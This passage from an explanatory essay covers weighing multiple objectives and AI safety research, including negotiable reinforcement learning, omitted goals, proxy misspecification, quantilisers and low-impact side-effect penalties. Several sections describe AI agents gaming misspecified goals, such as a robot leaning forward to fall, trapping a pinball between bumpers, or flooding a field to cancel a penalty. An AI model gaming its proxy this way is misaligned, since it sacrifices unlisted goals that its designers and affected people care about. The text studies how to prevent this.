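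### When two parties disagree about the facts

Sometimes the weights should change even though nobody's priorities have changed. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved this for a machine that acts for two parties with different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate it with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

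If a robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this arrangement. No fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the divisions tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

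The proof starts from the fact that the robot can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of values that Alice and Bob can expect form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of Alice's expected value, by her beliefs, and Bob's, by his. Each expected value is itself a sum over the things the robot might observe, with each term multiplied by the probability that person gave to the observation. Once the robot has observed o, it should maximise

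w₁P₁(o) × (Alice's expected value given o) + w₂P₂(o) × (Bob's expected value given o)

Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake nine times the probability Bob did. If the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his. If they agree about the probabilities, their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

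The shift can be large over many observations. Suppose a dam serves farmers and anglers, who start with equal weights. If the farmers' forecasts assign each year's actual weather 1.5 times the probability that the anglers' forecasts do, the farmers have 7.6 times the anglers' weight after five years. Discounting also shifts the weights, but on a timetable that everyone can work out in advance.

This kind of efficiency may not be desirable. Dividing the cake in half produces a total value of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, which is less than the 20 from half the cake. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

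The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, and that the loser won't back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if both sides are still willing to honour it after its hidden bets are settled. The anglers might well back out after losing most of their influence to five years of weather. A single manager with one set of beliefs doesn't have this problem, because the same forecasts apply to both farm water and fish habitat.

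### The order of the questions

Even when a person's priorities are stable, an analyst can find different weights depending on how they ask the questions. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen found that the order of even swaps changes people's choices, and the biases behind this effect can also change a recommendation based on weights.

Suppose a manager values a unit of farm water and a unit of fish habitat equally, but loss aversion makes them offer 20% less than a gain is worth to them. The analyst asks how much farm water they would give up for 8 more units of fish habitat. They offer 6.4 units, so the analyst infers a farm weight of 0.56 and recommends plan A. If the analyst instead asks how much fish habitat they would give up for 8 more units of farm water, they again offer 6.4 units, so the analyst infers a farm weight of 0.44 and recommends plan C.

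In this example, averaging the weights from both questions gives the correct answer of 0.5 because the errors are equal and opposite. Changing the wording can also reduce the error. In both questions above, scale compatibility (people's tendency to give more weight to the goal whose units they answer in) adds to the effect of loss aversion. If the analyst instead asks how much extra farm water would make up for a loss of fish habitat, loss aversion makes the answer too high and scale compatibility makes it too low, so the two biases partly cancel.

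People may also need to see some proposals before they can say what they want. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied AI programs that help people choose starting times for ten schools in San Francisco, with three possible times per school and 59,049 possible schedules. Other AI programs played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden utility function. Conversations led to the best schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% for a single exchange, even when the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start.

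This is good evidence that conversation uncovers priorities that are hard to state in advance. It is weak evidence about order effects in people, because each simulated person had a fixed utility function. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) describes a program that turns ordinary requests into settings for an optimiser, which Ceyhan used to assign food orders to couriers. The program sometimes misinterpreted what the user wanted, which is another source of error. Ceyhan therefore recommends showing users the settings so they can correct them.

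### When the choice changes the weights

Experience can change an agent's priorities. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that sets its priorities by counting how often its environment has rewarded each goal. Suppose people rewarded good conduct in 90 of its first 100 cases and the task in the other 10. If the agent then moves to a setting that rewards only the task, it takes 80 more cases before the two goals have equal priority. If it had instead seen 1,000 cases in the same proportion, it would take 800. Longer experience therefore makes the priorities harder to reverse, but they start to shift at once. After 20 task-only cases, the agent with 100 earlier cases puts the task ahead of conduct a quarter of the time, up from a tenth.

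Unlike that agent, people often choose their own environment. The mildest case is Simon's example of someone who doesn't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten it. The person may be discovering a taste they already had, and trying a small piece risks little.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices that people can't sample in this way, such as having a first child. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for them, and that it may change what they care about. They therefore can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

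The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future values as one more uncertainty. Someone who can't imagine being a parent can still use parents' reports to estimate how likely they would be to value it. This seems right, but those reports can't show whether the person should judge by their present values or by the ones they would acquire. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves.

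Suppose the reservoir manager's farm weight is 0.6 now, but they will turn against whichever extreme plan they choose. After several seasons of plan A, they would miss the fish and their farm weight would fall to 0.3. After several seasons of plan C, it would rise to 0.8.

| Plan | Value by present weights | Value by later weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5.2 | 3.6 |

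A is best by the manager's present weights, but B is best by the weights the manager would have later, because B's equal scores make it worth 5 under any weights. If the manager averages the two columns, B is best only when the later self counts for more than three quarters of the total. Pettigrew's approach also requires the utilities of different selves to be on a common scale, which is the same difficulty the manager faced in comparing farms with fish.

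## Side effects and goals left off the list

A goal left off the list gets no weight in the decision, and people leave off many. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those they had already written down in some form.

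| Decision | Students | Goals ticked, on average | Missing from their own lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students were making this decision at the time and had a week to think about it, but they still missed more than half of their goals. The missed goals also mattered. When the executives ranked their top ten a week later, 35% had not thought of the goal they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. On a nine-point scale, the internship students rated the goals they had thought of 7.4 on average and those they had missed 6.8.

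Keeney found a similar gap at Seagate, a disc drive maker that was combining about a dozen software firms into one company. He interviewed 12 executives about the new company's objectives, and their answers produced a list of 39. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half.

People may tick goals on a printed list that would never have affected their choice, and some entries overlapped, such as making networking contacts and meeting interesting people. The ratings suggest that people weren't simply agreeing to everything, since an implausible goal that the researchers added to the rating form scored only 2.9. But Bond and colleagues didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. An omission does little harm if the options that do well on the listed goals also do well on the missing one. It matters if the reservoir manager forgets fish habitat,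 because plan A, the best for farms, is the worst for fish.

Asking people to check their lists hardly helps. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), students who only reviewed their lists added about half a goal on average. Those who first read that most people miss over half of their significant objectives added 2.8 goals, and those who also had to find at least nine more added 4.9. The added goals were as important to them as the original ones. Showing people a few sample goals didn't help, perhaps because it focused their attention on similar ones.

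Even with good prompts, people leave goals off their lists. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed their goals twice, the second time with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" to broaden their thinking. Across both attempts, they still missed about 9 of the 22 or so goals they eventually ticked.

### Why hard optimisation makes omissions costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who gives a robot an incomplete list of goals. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from rising indefinitely, because C also rises with each of them. The robot maximises a proxy utility function that uses only some of the attributes.

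Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If no score can fall below zero and the site starts with high diversity and well-being, optimisation might proceed like this:

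| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, because revenue and engagement start so low that moving resources to them helps more than it hurts. After the midway point, moving more resources to them does more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

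Their main theorem gives the conditions under which utility can fall without limit. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The robot then eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes are listed, as long as at least one is missing.

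The proof starts with the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. The robot can beat that score by reducing an unlisted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to increase a listed one. Since the robot maximises the proxy, its final state scores higher than any possible state worth u or more, and so must be worth less than u.

To see what the condition excludes, imagine that the dam's manager divides 10 units between farm water x and groundwater g, and tells a machine only about farm water. If every unit of either is always worth the same, the machine can drain the groundwater without reducing the total. If each further unit is worth half as much as the one before, utility could be

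U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ᵍ

An even split is then worth about −0.06. A split of 10 units for farms and 0 for groundwater is worth −1, and a split of 20 for farms and −10 for groundwater is worth about −1,024.

The theorem assumes that the robot can always gain on the proxy by giving up more of an unlisted attribute. But farms can only use so much water, and a fish stock can't fall below zero. In practice, the loss is limited by how bad the unlisted attributes can get, though it may still far outweigh any gain on the listed ones.

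### Holding things constant and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can avoid this loss in several ways. One is to have the robot keep every unlisted attribute exactly as it was. A proxy that values the listed attributes correctly then can't cause the loss, because nothing else changes. This is difficult because the robot has to protect attributes nobody has told it about.

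The person can also keep changing the proxy. This requires an efficient robot, meaning one that reduces unlisted attributes only to improve listed ones. If the robot might simply destroy things, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. Otherwise, the person should list the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. On the website, a little more revenue at the start adds 0.5 to utility per unit of resource, while a little more diversity adds only 0.07, so the designers chose the right proxy for the start. Midway, each of the four attributes adds 0.1, and the designers should switch the robot off. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly enough for them to notice.

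Under stronger assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each stage, the person lists only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the robot holds the rest constant.

These results make a good case for revising goals as their effects appear. They help less with goals that people don't think of, because choosing the right proxy requires comparing the listed attributes with the unlisted ones. For example, someone who has forgotten about groundwater can't make that comparison until a well runs dry.

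### Whether a modest target helps

A robot that only needs a proxy score of 10 could stop midway, where the website's true utility is highest. With a target of 12, it could still reach a true utility of 19.5, but with a target of 14, it could reach only 16. A lower target therefore gives the robot more room to serve goals that nobody listed.

But the target doesn't ensure that the robot uses that room well. Scores of (5, 5, 0, 0) also meet a target of 10, but their true utility is 10, below the 14.1 that a maximiser reaches. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan could stop at either (5, 5, 5, 5) or (5, 5, 0, 0), because both score the same on the listed goals.

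A modest target can also lead to extreme actions if the agent wants to be certain of meeting it. *Low impact* gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to make as sure as possible that it is full. Filling one cauldron is a small goal, but an agent trying to remove all doubt that it is full can always do more.

A satisficer needs a second rule for choosing among the acceptable plans. Dima and colleagues designed agents to meet a target on average. These agents can use such a rule because several mixtures of actions usually meet the same target. The rule could favour actions that people ordinarily take, or actions that change little beyond what the target requires.

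### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the idea of favouring ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine that maximises its winnings on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those human traders take. It ranks them by the listed goals and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

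If D(a) is the ordinary probability of an action a, the quantiliser chooses that action with probability of at most D(a)/q. For any unlisted harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of ordinary behaviour)

With q = 0.1, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. If one ordinary release schedule in a thousand wipes out the fish, the quantiliser picks such a schedule at most once in a hundred choices. A maximiser might pick it every time, if it supplied the most farm water.

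Choosing q means weighing gains on the listed goals against possible unlisted harm. Suppose ordinary actions score anywhere from 0 to 10 on those goals, with all scores equally likely, and do 0.1 points of unlisted harm on average.

| Share q | Average listed score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copy ordinary behaviour) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
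| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |

A share of about 0.14 gives the best guarantee here. Narrowing the share from the best tenth to the best hundredth adds less than half a point to the listed score but allows nine more points of harm.

No other rule can do better on the listed goals while keeping the same bound for every possible harm. If a rule made some action more than ten times as likely as usual, and all the harm came from that action, the tenfold bound would fail. A rule that keeps the bound can therefore make the best actions at most ten times as likely as usual, and the quantiliser reaches that limit.

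### What the bound assumes

A quantiliser is only safe if ordinary behaviour is already fairly safe. If managers ruin the habitat in one season out of five, a limit of ten times the ordinary risk allows a quantiliser to ruin it every season. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to list some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable for sudden disasters but less convincing for slow damage, which people can cause for years without noticing.

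The harm also has to be low without unlisted benefits offsetting it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases in which an action's unlisted effects can be good or bad. If half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 points of unlisted good and the other half do 1,000 points of unlisted harm, ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. But if the harmful half scores better on the listed goals, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks a harmful action every time. Carey proves that if unlisted effects have no limit in either direction, only copying ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee.

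Repeated choices can also push the risk above the bound. Suppose that ordinary managers dry out the habitat in 1% of seasons, at random, and that the fish can survive one dry season but not two in a row. Under ordinary management, the chance that two given seasons are both dry is 1 in 10,000. A quantiliser that picks from the best tenth each season could dry out the habitat 10% of the time, raising the chance of losing the fish to 1 in 100, a hundredfold increase. Picking from the best tenth of whole two-season plans restores the tenfold limit, but that requires knowing which long plans are ordinary.

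Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, a hopping robot was given the goal of leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. A maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people doing each task and beat the maximiser in all three.

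Quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only when they copied the best hundredth of the recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against maximising a bad proxy than for choosing quantilising over imitation.

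A simpler method has a similar bound. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling N ordinary actions and taking the best. An action can be chosen only if it is in the sample, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as usual.

The same comment points out that developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over everything the model does, so penalising it gives less protection against rare disasters than quantilising does. If the original model takes a disastrous action once in a million times, a new model that takes it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of about 1.1. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a larger divergence, 2.3, but it can't take that action more than once in 100,000 times.

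### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the agent take unusual actions but subtracts points for changing the world:

score = task score − λ × (change from a baseline)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list several ways to measure the change, including how far the world departs from its default course and how irreversible the change is.

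Relative reachability measures which situations the agent could still bring about. In a puzzle based on the video game Sokoban, an agent has to move a box that blocks its path. It can push the box down into a corner, where the box stays forever, or push it to the left, which takes more steps but leaves the agent able to put it back. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any situation where the box is elsewhere, so a large enough penalty for losing those situations makes the longer route worthwhile.

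Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Suppose draining the lake leaves the best possible farm score at 10 but lowers the best possible fish score from 10 to 2 and the best possible power score from 7 to 3. The average change is 4, so with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 the agent loses 2 points. Boating isn't on the list, but the penalty protects it indirectly, because an agent that keeps the lake full for fish and power also keeps it usable for boats. This works only for forgotten goals that depend on the same things as the goals in the set.

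An agent can also preserve its own abilities while harming other people. A dam controller might keep all its own options open and still leave a village downstream without water. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues therefore supplement the agent's own reward with the future rewards that others in the environment can expect. The designer then has to estimate what those others want, and may leave out some of their goals too.

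All these measures depend on the baseline. Each of the obvious choices can reward bad behaviour:

| Baseline | Example of what can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The world at the start | The fish stock is recovering by itself, and the agent holds it down to prevent a change. |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a field from a flood, then floods it to cancel the penalty. |
| The world if the agent does nothing from now on | The agent has left a gate open, and pays no penalty for letting the water pour out. |

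Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, uses a version of the second baseline, a world in which the AI had never existed. The third baseline avoids the incentive to undo good work, but only by leaving out the continuing effects of the agent's earlier actions. A designer can fix this by penalising the agent, when it opens the gate, for the later effects of opening it, which requires a model good enough to predict them.

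### Weighted penalties and thresholds

According to Smith and colleagues, designers of low-impact agents have typically subtracted a weighted penalty, as in the formula above. This has the same weakness as any weighted sum. If a reservoir plan's impact is 10 minus its fish score, no value of λ selects plan B, but a limit of 5 on impact does.

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues kept impact as a separate objective and tried several priority orders with thresholds. They compared the resulting agents with an ordinary learner that had only the task reward, so the experiment is better evidence about whether to count impact at all than about whether thresholds work better than weighted penalties.

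Their measure of impact is potential-based, meaning that it gives every state of the world a score, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that score. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so damage that the agent repairs doesn't lower its total reward. The designer doesn't have to write a new measure for each task.

Vamplew and colleagues also found that thresholds work poorly when what the agent has learned is noisy, probably because small errors can move an action across a threshold. If the threshold is zero harm and a slight error makes a harmless action appear to do 0.01 points of harm, the agent rejects the action, however useful it is. A weighted penalty with λ = 10 would subtract only 0.1 points from the action's score.

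Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a compromise without a sharp threshold. Their most successful formula transforms the score on each objective and then adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

The penalty for harm grows much faster than the reward for task gains. A task gain of 10 is worth 2.4, which outweighs a harm of 1 (−1.7) but not a harm of 2 (−6.4). No realistic gain could make up for a harm of 10, which counts as about −22,000. The rule therefore tolerates small harms, like a weighted penalty, and blocks large ones, like a threshold.

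In one of the test worlds, an agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. It can carry both at once, but it may then drop and break one. Smith and colleagues found that an agent using their formula learned this task faster than one using a thresholded method. This is encouraging, though the world is tiny, and the designers knew about the breakage in advance and gave the agent a separate score for it.

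The formula's results also depend on the units used for the scores. Doubling every score turns the gain of 10 and harm of 1 into a gain of 20 and a harm of 2, which are worth 3.0 and −6.4. The agent would then refuse a trade it had accepted before, although only the units had changed.
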